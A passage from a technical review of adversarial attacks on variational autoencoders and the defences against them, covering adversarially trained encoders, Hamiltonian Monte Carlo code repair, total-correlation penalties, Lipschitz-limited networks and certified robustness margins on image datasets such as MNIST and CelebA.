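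The pattern across attributes stayed the same. AVAE scored 83.9% for baldness and 89.8% for moustaches, but 3.0% for smiling, 5.4% for gender and 6.5% for lipstick. Combining AVAE with SE raised the gender and lipstick scores to about 11%. Always giving the same answer would still have scored higher on every task.

Even without an attack, AVAE lost some accuracy on the evenly split attributes. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 78.5% for smiling, from 87.6% to 82.6% for gender, and from 84.5% to 80.4% for lipstick. It hardly changed for the lopsided attributes, but a classifier can still score well on those after losing most of its information about them. So the encoder may have become more robust partly by recording less about the face.

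### Repairing the code after an attack

Retraining doesn't help someone who has to use an existing VAE. The defence of Kuzina and colleagues starts with the encoder's code as a first guess and uses the decoder to look for a better one, without changing either network.

A code is probable under the exact distribution implied by the decoder and the prior if it decodes to something close to the image and is not unusual under the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for drawing samples from such a distribution through a long series of small random moves. The defence uses one of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the code like a ball rolling over a landscape with height

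U(z) = −log p(x_a | z) − log p(z)

where x_a is the attacked image. Low ground corresponds to probable codes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Encode the attacked image and draw a starting code z.
2. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum vector m from a standard Gaussian.
3. Take a number of small steps of size η. In each one, change m by half a step in the downhill direction of U, move z by η · m, and change m by another half step.
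4. Calculate the total energy, U(z) + ½‖m‖², before and after the move. Accept the new code with probability 1 if the energy has fallen, and otherwise with probability exp(energy before − energy after). If the move fails, return to the old code.
5. Repeat from step 2 several hundred times, and pass the final code to the decoder or classifier.

The defender doesn't have the original image, so they search for codes that fit the attacked one. This can work because the two images look almost the same. A decoder that produces clean digits cannot reproduce the attacker's faint pattern, so the code that best fits the attacked image should be close to the code for the original.

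### What the theory guarantees

Kuzina and colleagues prove a version of this argument. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is always between 0 and 1. For an original image x and its attacked version x_a,

TV( repaired codes for x_a, encoder's codes for x ) ≤ TV( repaired codes for x_a, exact codes for x_a ) + √( ½ · KL( encoder's codes for x ‖ exact codes for x ) ) + remainder

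The total variation distance on the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the chain runs longer. The square-root term reflects the encoder's inaccuracy on the untouched image, and searching cannot remove it. The remainder comes from the difference between the exact distributions for the two images, and it shrinks faster than the square root of the perturbation's size. The divergence between these distributions is zero when the images are identical and can never be negative, so it is flat at that point and a tiny perturbation hardly raises it.

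The bound has little bearing on the experiments, though. The result for the remainder holds only in the limit of very small perturbations, while the attacks changed pixels by up to 0.1 or 0.2. The bound also rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 2, because the square root is then 1, the largest possible distance. With 64 entries in the code, that is an average divergence of about 0.03 per entry.

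### Results and running cost

Kuzina and colleagues attacked 50 test images per dataset, ten times each, with 50 PGD steps. They scored untargeted attacks on the code by the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, where 1 means identical. In separate attacks on linear classifiers, they measured accuracy. The table shows results at a radius of 0.1, first before the repair and then after it.

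| Dataset and task | Similarity of reconstructions | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 8 → 25 | 90 → 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0 → 14 | 78 → 56 |
| Color MNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 4 → 16 | 100 → 42 |
| Color MNIST, colour | 0.36 → 0.96 | 6 → 68 | 100 → 100 |

The defence restores pictures much better than labels. On Color MNIST, the repaired reconstructions are almost identical to the originals, but the digit classifier is right only 16% of the time. SE and AVAE reached about 90% accuracy at the same radius, although the underlying VAEs differ.

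The last column contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that performance on unattacked inputs does not decrease. The claim holds for reconstruction, where the error fell from 261 to 206 on Color MNIST, but classification accuracy for unattacked coloured digits dropped from 100% to 42%. This is probably because the classifier learned from the encoder's means, whereas the repair returns a random draw from a different distribution. A code drawn this way can decode to a good picture and still fall on the wrong side of a classification threshold. Training the classifier on repaired codes might recover some of the lost accuracy, but Kuzina and colleagues do not report trying it.

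The defence was also tested on a pretrained CelebA model of NVAE, a large VAE with many layers of codes. It made the reconstructions of attacked faces more similar to the originals at radii of 0.05 and 0.1, but the test used only 20 photographs and did not measure attributes or identity.

The extra computation happens when the model is used rather than during training. Each step of the search needs the slope of U, which requires running the decoder forwards and backwards. On MNIST, 500 rounds of 20 steps take about 10,000 such passes for each image. Encoding a digit took 0.0001 seconds without the defence and 0.05 seconds with 500 rounds. For a face in NVAE, the time rose from 0.4 seconds to about 32 seconds with 500 rounds and 63 seconds with 1,000. Fewer rounds may be enough, since most of the benefit on MNIST and Color MNIST came within the first 100.

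### Whether the repair supports the diagnosis

The repair's success on coloured digits supports the view that the encoder is at fault. The attack must have disrupted the encoder's approximation to the distribution of codes implied by the decoder, but not that distribution itself. Cemgil and colleagues also assumed this when they designed AVAE.

The small improvement for clothing is harder to interpret. The search may not have run long enough to escape a bad starting point, the attack may also have changed the exact distribution, or the decoder may be steep. The results are consistent with any of these explanations.

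Kuzina and colleagues also tested whether the search brings codes back from improbable regions. Over 500 attacks on MNIST, the repaired codes were more probable for the original image than the attacked codes were, with a p-value of 0.029. This is weak evidence because the search looks for codes that are probable for an almost identical image, so it should improve any poor starting point, whatever its cause.

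### An attacker who knows about the defence

In the main experiments, the attacker had the encoder and, where relevant, the classifier, but did not account for the repair. Kuzina and colleagues consider this reasonable because the repair depends on the decoder, which an attacker may not have. But in the compression scenario, the attacker has a copy of the whole model.

In one experiment, the attacker therefore searched for a perturbation that would move the repaired code instead of the original one. The attacks mostly failed, and the reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the input images were. At large radii, the successful perturbations no longer looked like noise and turned a 4 into a 0 or a 9, so a person would also have read a different digit. With an ideal encoder, an attacker could reach a different digit only by making this kind of visible change.

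It is still unclear whether the defence can withstand a determined attacker. The repair is random, so each PGD step aims at a slightly different target, and the search may have failed because its directions were noisy. An attacker could average the direction over several runs of the chain, though this would take more computation. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that they used only PGD, and that stronger attacks designed around a specific defence already existed for classifiers. They also scored this experiment by the similarity of reconstructions. Flipping a label is easier for an attacker, and the repaired codes were already failing to prevent that when the attacker ignored the defence.

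## Encoder noise and local sensitivity, 2019 to 2023

While Cemgil and colleagues changed the encoder's training images, Willetts and colleagues at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute in London worked on the noise that the encoder adds to its codes. They posted their first results in 2019 and published an expanded version in 2021. They started from the observation that a VAE with almost no noise behaves like a lookup table. With more noise, the distributions for neighbouring codes overlap, and the decoder cannot reliably tell their photographs apart. Training can then lower the reconstruction error by giving similar photographs neighbouring codes.

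This argument is incomplete. Noise in the codes can rearrange the training images in the latent space, but it does not directly constrain how the encoder responds to the faint patterns that attackers add. Experiments are needed to determine whether the noise still helps against attacks.

### Penalising dependence between code entries

Raising β in a β-VAE increases the overlap, because it pushes every σ towards 1. It also pushes every μ towards 0, which erases the differences between photographs. Willetts and colleagues looked for a penalty that would do less damage. They pooled the encoder's distributions for all N training images into one distribution, q(z), and penalised its total correlation:

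KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … )

Here q(z₁) is the distribution of the first entry on its own, q(z₂) that of the second, and so on. The total correlation is zero when the entries are independent.

Suppose a code has two entries and the training images use only the codes (−1, −1) and (1, 1), equally often. If the entries were independent, the codes (−1, 1) and (1, −1) would occur too, so the total correlation is positive (log 2, or about 0.69). The penalty pushes the encoder to use those two missing codes. It cannot remove every gap, because if the images used all four codes equally, the total correlation would be zero and the space between the codes would still be empty.

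An earlier model, the β-TCVAE, already used this penalty. Its designers wanted each entry of the code to stand for one feature, such as the rotation of a face. Willetts and colleagues found no simple relation between how well a model achieved that and how hard it was to attack. They were interested in the noise instead. On CelebA with β = 10, the noise in the β-VAE levelled off, while in the β-TCVAE it reached higher values and the ELBO worsened less. A practical drawback of the penalty is that estimating q(z), which depends on the whole dataset, takes large batches. They used 1,024 images per training step.

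In the attack that made an ordinary VAE turn an image of Hugh Jackman into one of Anna Wintour, the β-TCVAE's output did not look like Wintour, but it was also a poor picture of Jackman.

### The Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues turned to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes, to get sharper reconstructions. The encoder computes the first layer from the image, then each further layer from the image and the layer before it. In the simplest design, the decoder receives only the first layer. Penalising total correlation did not make that design more robust, and they suspect this is because an attacker has to control only the layer that the decoder uses.

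Their Seatbelt-VAE passes every layer to the decoder and applies the penalty to the top one:

ELBO − (β − 1) · total correlation of the top layer

With a single layer, the Seatbelt-VAE is the β-TCVAE, and if β is also 1, it is an ordinary VAE. A four-layer model for CelebA has codes of 256, 128, 64 and 32 entries. The attacker has to match the target's codes in all the layers at once. In the Jackman example, the Seatbelt-VAE's output under attack still resembled Jackman.

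The numerical tests used computer-generated chairs and faces. The researchers tried to match the target's codes under two measures of distance, and also attacked the output directly. For each model and type of attack, they ran 500 attacks, combining 10 pairs of images with 50 weights for the penalty on the perturbation's size. The penalised models did better than ordinary VAEs against all three types of attack, and the layered ones did best. For the deepest models with the largest β, the loss the attacker tried to minimise ended up about ten million times as high as for an ordinary VAE.

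The ten-million-fold rise in the attacker's loss exaggerates the benefit. An attacker who changes nothing gets a loss equal to the divergence between the codes of the two original images, so a competent search never ends much above that value. The rise therefore means that the ordinary VAE's loss was tiny, that the codes of the original images were further apart in the new model, or both. The negative log-probability of the target image, given the attacked code, only doubled. With a Gaussian decoder, this quantity grows with the squared pixel distance, so, ignoring constants, the reconstruction stayed about 40% further from the target.

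The earlier test with classifiers on the codes also covered the new models. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 72 | 15 | 57 | 16 |
| β-TCVAE | 69 | 46 | 49 | 26 |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78 | 57 | 48 | 39 |

On house numbers, the Seatbelt-VAE improved accuracy both with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10, it lost 9 points without an attack and gained 23 under attack. These figures are not comparable with the adversarial accuracies of SE and AVAE, because this attacker aimed at the code of another image, with a fixed penalty on the perturbation, and did not try to fool the classifier. The penalty may also keep the perturbation small when the search progresses slowly. Willetts and colleagues saw this with the Seatbelt-VAE, where the search stayed close to the original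 image.

### A margin around each photograph

None of these scores tells a user how large a perturbation a given VAE can withstand. Camuto and colleagues, a group with largely the same members, set out to calculate it. Since the reconstruction changes continuously and the encoder is random, their definition needs both a tolerance r and a probability. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation δ if

P( ‖g(μ(x + δ) + σ(x) · noise) − g(μ(x))‖ ≤ r ) > 0.5

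so that the noisy reconstruction of the altered photograph lands within r of the normal, noise-free reconstruction more often than not. The margin of a photograph is the Euclidean length below which this holds for every perturbation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the margin is at least

σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the entries of the code, and p is the probability that the reconstruction of an unattacked photograph stays within r. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. J is the matrix of the slopes of μ at the photograph, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.

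With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.9 and a norm of 0.5, the margin is 0.1 × 1.28 / 0.5, or about 0.26. If the encoder's slopes were half as steep, the norm would be 0.25 and the margin about 0.51.

The proof has three steps:

1. Without an attack, a share p of the noisy codes decodes to within r of the normal reconstruction. Moving the mean reduces that share.
2. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the codes that decode acceptably from those that do not, and it lies across the direction with the least noise. The share then falls to one half once the mean has moved by σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p).
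3. A pixel change of length d moves the mean by at most about ‖J‖ · d, so the attacker needs a change at least as long as that movement divided by ‖J‖.

The result assumes Gaussian noise that is independent between entries, a p above one half, and an attack that leaves σ unchanged. To support the last assumption, Camuto and colleagues cite the attacks described earlier, in which perturbations of length up to 10 did most of their damage by changing the mean. A designer can also make the assumption hold exactly by fixing σ at the same value for every image, which usually reduces performance only slightly.

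The result also assumes that μ is close to linear over the whole margin. A ReLU network is exactly linear until the perturbation reaches the next kink. The assumption is the result's weakest point when the encoder is steep, because μ may be even steeper a short distance from the photograph, and this cannot be detected from the slopes at the photograph.

Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be small. A perturbation of length 0.26, spread evenly over the 12,288 values of the example face, changes each value by 0.0023, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attribute attack on faces could use a perturbation of length 11.1. The guarantee is small partly because the norm combines the slopes in all directions. If an encoder with 64 entries stretched 64 directions equally, the norm would be eight times the actual stretch, and the guaranteed margin would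 be eight times too short.

Camuto and colleagues compared the formula's values with margins they measured by attack, using five networks and 25 images for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The measured margins increased almost linearly with the formula's values. Images with larger measured margins also lost less log-probability in the most damaging attack on the output. The measured margins depend on the strength of the attack, and a stronger one might have found smaller perturbations that worked.

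### Noise helps through training

Raising σ can shrink the margin σ · Φ⁻¹(p), because p also depends on σ. One example is a code with one entry and a fixed linear decoder whose picture stays within the tolerance r as long as the code is within 0.3 of its normal value. For this decoder, adding noise always shrinks the margin. With σ = 0.1, p is 0.997 and the margin is 0.28. The margin falls to 0.22 with σ = 0.2 and to 0.14 with σ = 0.3. With σ = 0.5, the noise alone pushes the picture outside the tolerance more than half the time, and there is no guarantee left.

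However, when they trained MNIST models with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to σ, the measured margin at r = 4 grew with each increase. Unlike in the calculation, these networks trained with the extra noise and could adapt to it. Camuto and Willetts (2021), in *Variational Autoencoders*, worked out that training with more noise favours a flatter decoder. The average squared error of a noisy reconstruction is the squared error of the average reconstruction plus the variance around it. Where the decoder has slope w along one entry of the code, noise of size σ contributes w²σ² to that variance. A slope of 10 therefore adds 1 to the average squared error when σ is 0.1 and 100 when σ is 1.

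Camuto and Willetts acknowledge that σ affects the encoder's slopes only indirectly, so they propose adding Gaussian noise to the photographs as well during training. The divergence term contains ½‖μ‖², and noise of size s in the pixels raises its average by about

½ · s² · ‖J‖²

which penalises a steep encoder directly. The penalty is light, however. With s = 0.1, a single direction in which the encoder stretches distances by a factor of 1 costs 0.005, while the whole divergence term is usually several units or more. A factor of about 1 in the right direction is roughly what an attribute attack on faces needs to reach another person's code. Cemgil and colleagues had the same difficulty when they chose SE's second image at random.

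In small fully connected VAEs, whose Lipschitz constants could be estimated, more code noise lowered the decoder's constant and more pixel noise lowered the encoder's. The effect on robustness was less clear because the error bands for different noise levels overlapped. The inequality gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it cannot certify that any network is safe. Barrett and colleagues obtained certified margins by directly limiting the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder.

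### The most harmful small perturbation

The norm in the margin formula adds up the encoder's slopes in every direction, but an attacker needs only the steepest one. Khan and Storkey showed in 2023 how to calculate it without a search. For a small perturbation η, and the same noise draw before and after, the code moves by

J_μ η + noise · J_σ η

where J_μ and J_σ are the matrices of slopes of μ and σ. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross terms vanish on average and the expected squared movement is

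ηᵀ G η, with G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

When the squared movement ηᵀGη is at its maximum for a fixed length of η, the derivative of ηᵀGη − λ‖η‖² with respect to η is zero. This gives Gη = λη, so η is an eigenvector of G, a direction that G scales without turning. The squared movement is then λ‖η‖², which is largest for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ.

In the earlier two-entry example, a pixel change of length 1 could move one entry by 5 or the other by 1. If σ is constant, G has eigenvalues 25 and 1. An attacker who follows the pattern for eigenvalue 25 moves the code by 0.5 with a perturbation of length 0.1. For very small perturbations, the encoder's local stretch is the square root of the largest eigenvalue, here 5. The norm used by Camuto and colleagues would be √26, or about 5.1.

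On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, one step along this eigenvector changed the reconstructions markedly but the input images little. Checking a photograph this way takes little compute, but it covers only untargeted attacks with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation. PGD recalculates the direction at each step, so it can exploit curvature that a single step misses.

Khan and Storkey compute two scores from the eigenvalues. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue, and should be low in a robust encoder. The von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ log λ, is meant to show whether a few directions dominate. The spectral radius is the safer guide, because their interpretation of the entropy is doubtful. They take a low value to mean that all directions are similar, but if the eigenvalues are first scaled to add up to 1, two equal ones give the maximum, 0.69, and the pair in the example gives only 0.16.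 Without the scaling, the entropy depends on the size of the eigenvalues as well as how evenly they are spread.

The eigenvalue fell as β rose, and larger steps were then needed to damage the reconstructions. The attack's formula complicates this comparison of step sizes, because it sets the length of a step to a chosen factor multiplied by the eigenvalue. If the experiments followed that formula, models with a low β and large eigenvalues also received larger changes to their images.

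The spectral radius is limited as a measure because it depends on the scale of the codes. Dividing every code by 10 and making the decoder ten times as steep would cut the eigenvalues by a factor of 100 without changing any reconstruction. Khan and Storkey removed this problem by repeating the analysis with the decoder's slopes included, and the largest eigenvalue still fell as β increased. However, a VAE that returned the same blurred picture for every input would still get a perfect score on this version.

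### Training on blended images

To avoid the blur that comes with a large β, Khan and Storkey used mixup, the blending of training images and their codes described earlier. With codes z₁ and z₂ for the two images and α for the share of the first, each blend is

x_m = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ and z_m = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The method then adds a penalty to the training loss:

‖z_m − f(x_m)‖ + ‖g(z_m) − x_m‖

where f(x_m) is the encoder's code for the blended image. The left-hand part makes the encoder's output change evenly along the line between two photographs, which rules out a sudden jump on that line. The other part trains the decoder on the codes in between. They draw α from a distribution that favours the extremes, so in about 41% of the blends one image supplies at least 90% of the mixture.

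On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, mixup lowered the spectral radius, and it took larger steps to spoil the reconstructions. The reconstructions Khan and Storkey show for untouched inputs look faithful. They did not test the method with PGD, with a classifier on the codes, or on faces. The blended images also lie only on the lines between photographs, and the pattern an attacker adds to a face rarely points towards another photograph. Khan and Storkey note that some empty regions may remain, depending on dataset size and penalty weight.

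### Whether a larger β protects the picture

Camuto and colleagues reported that VAEs with a larger β had larger margins and kept a higher log-probability for the original image under attack. Kuzina and colleagues tested the same claim on Fashion-MNIST in 2021 and reached a different conclusion. They used values of β up to 10 and perturbations of length at most 1. For each attack, they measured how similar the reconstructions were and used a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the code's distribution had moved.

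A larger β helped as measured by the divergence but not by the reconstructions, because the attacked pictures were still reconstructed closer to the target than to the original, and the altered inputs were no more distorted than before.

The divergence gives this result partly because it measures the movement of the mean relative to σ. For a β-VAE with a given decoder, Camuto and colleagues proved that the best possible encoder distribution is proportional to

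p(z) · p(x | z)^(1/β)

which spreads out as β grows. Take a linear decoder and a code with one entry, where σ is 0.1 at β = 1. At β = 10, σ is 0.30, but the slope of the encoder mean has fallen by only 8%. The same perturbation moves the code almost as far as before, while the divergence drops to roughly an eleventh. A real decoder would also change during training, but the example shows how the score can improve without the attack becoming much weaker.

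Camuto and colleagues measured how far a reconstruction moves or how much log-probability it loses. These measures have a different bias, which is that they make a VAE look more robust if it produces blurred, similar pictures, since those change less under attack. Kuzina and colleagues compared the attacked picture with both the target and the original, a method less affected by this bias.

In their 2022 work on repairing codes, Kuzina and colleagues trained each regularised model with β = 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust value for each measure, which gave these models a better chance of doing well. The β-TCVAEs had a single layer. The similarity and accuracy scores come from the same kinds of attack used to test the repair.

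| Dataset and model | Similarity, radius 0.1 | Similarity, radius 0.2 | Accuracy (%), radius 0.1 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 8 | 579 |
| MNIST, β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 11 | 824 |
| MNIST, β-TCVAE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 5 | 828 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VAE | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0 | 814 |
| Fashion-MNIST, β-VAE | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0 | 1,021 |
| Fashion-MNIST, β-TCVAE | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0 | 980 |
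| Color MNIST (digit), VAE | 0.36 | 0.19 | 4 | 261 |
| Color MNIST (digit), β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8 | 366 |
| Color MNIST (digit), β-TCVAE | 0.35 | 0.23 | 8 | 366 |

The β-VAE kept its reconstructions somewhat more stable than an ordinary VAE did on digits, but it did worse on clothing. The large gain on Color MNIST needs checking because the two similarity scores and their standard errors are identical to those for plain MNIST, and one pair may be a copying mistake. Accuracy stayed close to zero in every case, so a larger β gives almost no protection against attacks that flip an attribute.

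The drawback appears in the last column, where the error rose by 20% to 43%. The 2021 experiments on Fashion-MNIST show why. The average divergence from the prior, which limits how much a code can reveal about its image, fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10. A value of 3.9 is enough to distinguish about 50 equally common pictures, and 15.1 is enough for several million. When a code doesn't identify which of many similar garments to draw, the decoder does best by drawing their average, which is blurry. Camuto and colleagues also found this limit. When β is too large, the reconstruction falls outside the tolerance even without an attack, so the VAE is not r-robust to any perturbation.

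### Whether more layers protect the picture

Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a large, deep hierarchical model, using weights its developers had trained on CelebA. They paired 15 original faces with 3 targets and matched the codes only in the top layers, which they expected to hold the general features of a face. The altered photographs stayed very close to the originals, with similarities between 0.97 and 0.99. The table shows how similar the reconstructions of the altered photographs were to those of the target and the original.

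| Top layers attacked | Similarity to target's reconstruction | Similarity to original's reconstruction | Divergence of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 270 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 281 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 328 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 803 |

When the attack targeted two layers, an almost unchanged photograph produced a face much more like the target than like the original. The reconstructions took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile. Attacking eight layers worked worst, even though the codes diverged most. That larger divergence is probably due in part to the score, which adds up the divergence over more layers. This is another case in which movement in the latent space poorly predicts how the picture changes.

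This is consistent with the results for the Seatbelt-VAE. NVAE has many layers but no penalty on total correlation, and Willetts and colleagues had found that using up to five layers without the penalty gave no extra robustness. The attacks also differed. Willetts and colleagues matched every layer at once, which worked slightly better on their models than attacking only the top or bottom layer. On NVAE, the attack worked better when it matched only the upper layers. Kuzina and colleagues did not attack a Seatbelt-VAE, so it is unknown how well one would resist a search over the top two or three layers with a fixed radius.

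Kuzina and colleagues scored the real faces and the faces altered in the NVAE attacks with a variant of the negative ELBO that replaces the encoder's distribution with the prior in some layers. Other researchers had proposed this score for spotting unusual images. The altered faces scored higher than the real ones at every setting they tried. A defender could use that gap to reject suspicious photographs, at least until attackers add the score to their objective.

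## Guarantees from Lipschitz limits

All the defences so far were scored against particular attacks, so a stronger attack might lower their scores. Barrett and colleagues considered this a serious worry for VAEs, because several defences for classifiers had looked strong until someone designed a better attack. They set out to build a VAE with a provable margin of safety, which no future attack could overturn.

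### How an attack can miss a weak spot

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of their objective. Backpropagation computes this gradient from the output back to the pixels, multiplying by the slopes of each layer. A layer's weight matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, by factors called its singular values. If three layers in a row each shrink the signal along a direction to a hundredth of its size, only a millionth of it reaches the pixels.

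In a linear network this would not matter, because the output hardly changes in such a direction either. In a nonlinear network, a direction that has little effect on the output near the original image can have a large effect further away, and an attack that gets no gradient signal in that direction never reaches that point. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* argues that near-zero singular values have made autoencoders look more robust than they are.

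Its remedy, GRILL, changes what the attacker maximises:

(change in the final output) × (sum of the changes after each intermediate layer)

By the product rule, one term of the gradient is the change in the output multiplied by the gradients of the intermediate layers. This term can still guide the search when the gradient of the output has nearly vanished. Attacks were weaker when they summed the changes in the layers without multiplying by the change in the output.

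The researchers looked for a single perturbation that would damage the reconstructions of many images, while limiting how much any pixel could change. They also attacked autoencoders protected by the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo repair that Kuzina and colleagues had proposed, and included the repair in the search. The table shows how much more, in per cent, GRILL distorted the output than the strongest older attack.

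| Model | Without a defence | Against the repair |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE (faces) | 38 to 57 | up to 102 |
| DiffAE, with a diffusion decoder (faces) | 14 to 16 | up to 15 |
| VAE with a total-correlation penalty (faces) | up to 13 | up to 35 |
| β-VAE (faces) | about equal | up to 78 |
| Masked autoencoder (general photographs) | about equal | no gain |

NVAE has near-zero singular values in many layers and showed the largest gain, as expected from the explanation. The comparison is narrower for NVAE and DiffAE than for the other models, because running their decoders takes a lot of compute and the older attacks on them targeted only the code. The repair still reduced the damage from every attack, but on NVAE the older attacks had caused only about half as much distortion as GRILL could.

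### A margin known before training

The margin that Camuto and colleagues had derived depends on slopes that researchers can measure only after training, and it holds only approximately. Barrett and colleagues instead impose limits in advance. The decoder may stretch any distance by at most a factor a, and the encoder mean by at most a factor b. The standard deviations σ are the same for every image. The proof considers one code drawn for the original image and one drawn for the altered image:

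1. If the two codes are within r/a of each other, the decoder's limit ensures that the two reconstructions are within r.
2. A perturbation of length d moves the encoder mean by at most b · d. The average squared distance between the two codes is therefore at most b²d² + 4‖σ‖², where the second term allows for the noise.
3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds a limit is at most its average divided by that limit. The chance that the reconstructions differ by more than r is therefore at most (b²d² + 4‖σ‖²) / (r/a)².

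The guarantee becomes weaker as the perturbation, the noise or either constant grows, and stronger as the tolerance r grows. Solving for d gives a margin that holds for every possible image:

√( (1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

Here ε is the required probability that the two reconstructions stay within r of each other, not the attack radius. If the expression under the root is negative, the formula gives no guarantee.

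The proof also gives another bound if Markov's inequality is replaced with a sharper estimate for sums of squared Gaussian draws. This bound has no closed formula but is easy to solve numerically. The larger of the two margins applies. For r = 8, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and codes with 10 entries, as in the experiments, the margins are as follows.

| a and b | ε | Margin from Markov's inequality | Margin from the sharper estimate |
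|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.02 | none |

At ε = 0.5, the simpler bound is better. The other is better when the user requires a higher probability and the constants are small, or when there is less noise. Doubling both constants reduces the margin by about three quarters, because the margin depends mainly on their product. Without noise, a perturbation of length d could move the reconstruction by at most abd, so the margin would be r/(ab), or 0.32 when both constants are 5.

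The guarantee these numbers give is weaker than it may seem. Switching 64 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white produces a distance of 8, so a reconstruction could stay within the tolerance and still show a different digit. With ε = 0.5, the guarantee also covers only slightly more than half of the random draws.

### Building the limit into the layers

A designer can cap a network's Lipschitz constant by capping the constant of each layer. If each of a network's L layers stretches distances by at most M^(1/L), the whole network stretches them by at most M. For three layers and M = 5, the limit for each layer is about 1.71.

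Barrett and colleagues first force each weight matrix W to stretch no direction by more than 1, and then multiply the layer's output by its share. The forcing step, Björck orthonormalisation, repeatedly replaces W with

W · ( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

which changes every singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Any value that starts between 0 and 1.73 ends up at or below 1 after a single round, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. They used 3 rounds for most of the training and 50 for the final adjustment.

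A layer that shrinks some directions uses less than the cap allows, and bringing every singular value up to 1 prevents this. The ReLU activation has the same drawback, since it can shorten a vector, as when it turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). They used GroupSort instead, which sorts small groups of entries, so (3, −2) becomes (−2, 3) and keeps its length.

The decoder ends in a sigmoid, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Barrett and colleagues count the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, but it is 1/4. A decoder with a nominal constant of 5 therefore has a true constant of at most 1.25, and using 1.25 in the formula raises the margin from 0.22 to 0.90.

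### Results on digits and clothing

The experiments used small, fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. To measure a margin, the researchers started with a large perturbation limit and ran the most damaging attack they could from several random starts. They then lowered the limit until the reconstructions stayed within r more than half the time. A better attack could reduce the measured margin, but never below the guaranteed one.

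On both datasets, every measured margin was larger than the guaranteed one, as expected. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are often fairly loose and consider this hard to avoid when a guarantee must cover every possible input. The miscounted sigmoid probably explains part of the gap.

On MNIST, the limited VAEs had larger measured margins on average than an ordinary VAE at every Lipschitz constant tested, and the margins grew as the constants fell. The amount of noise affected the margins much less. An attack that tried to make a 7 come out as a 2 was less successful on the limited VAE at each perturbation length, though it became more successful on both models as the length increased.

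Lowering the Lipschitz constants also steadily reduced reconstruction quality. Barrett and colleagues found that the useful range was about 5 to 10. Lower values degraded the reconstructions too much, and higher values left the VAE about as easy to attack as an ordinary one.

### What a small constant can mean

Like the spectral radius, the encoder's constant b depends on the scale of the codes, so a small value alone is not evidence of robustness. Dividing every code by 10 lowers b from 5 to 0.5 but raises a from 5 to 50. If the noise shrinks by the same factor, the margin formula gives the same result. An attribute classifier doesn't become more robust either, because its threshold is now ten times closer to the codes.

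A formula for another type of autoencoder has the same property. *Lipschitz-Driven Noise Robustness in VQ-AE for High-Frequency Texture Repair* (2024) concerns a network that repairs facial textures by replacing each code with the nearest of a fixed set of anchors. An altered image keeps its anchor if it lies within

(d − 2γ) / 2L

of a high-quality image. Here d is the smallest gap between anchors, γ is the largest distance from a high-quality image's code to its anchor, and L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the codes changes all three by the same factor and leaves the safe distance alone.

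The prior in a VAE is supposed to fix the scale of the codes, but a Lipschitz limit works against this. When Barrett and colleagues trained Lipschitz-limited models with two-entry codes, the codes spread far beyond the prior. They suspect that a decoder with limited slope needs widely separated codes to produce different pictures. With codes this spread out, a code drawn from the prior is often one the decoder has not been trained on. Raising the weight β on the divergence term reduced the spread.

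A Lipschitz limit may also degrade results more for some examples than for others. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation via Lipschitz-Regularised Variational Autoencoders* (2023), which limits the decoder for privacy reasons, points out that the encoder has two poor options for an unusual training example. It can place the example near the centre of the prior, where the decoder cannot rebuild it properly, or far out, where codes are rare. In a collection of faces, this would affect the people who look least like the rest.

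The VAE must still give different people different codes, which puts a lower bound on ab. Suppose two photographs are 33 apart, the distance used earlier for two different people. If the VAE reconstructs each to within 5 of the original, the reconstructions are at least 23 apart, so ab must be at least 23/33, or about 0.7. Telling people apart therefore does not in itself require a steep model.

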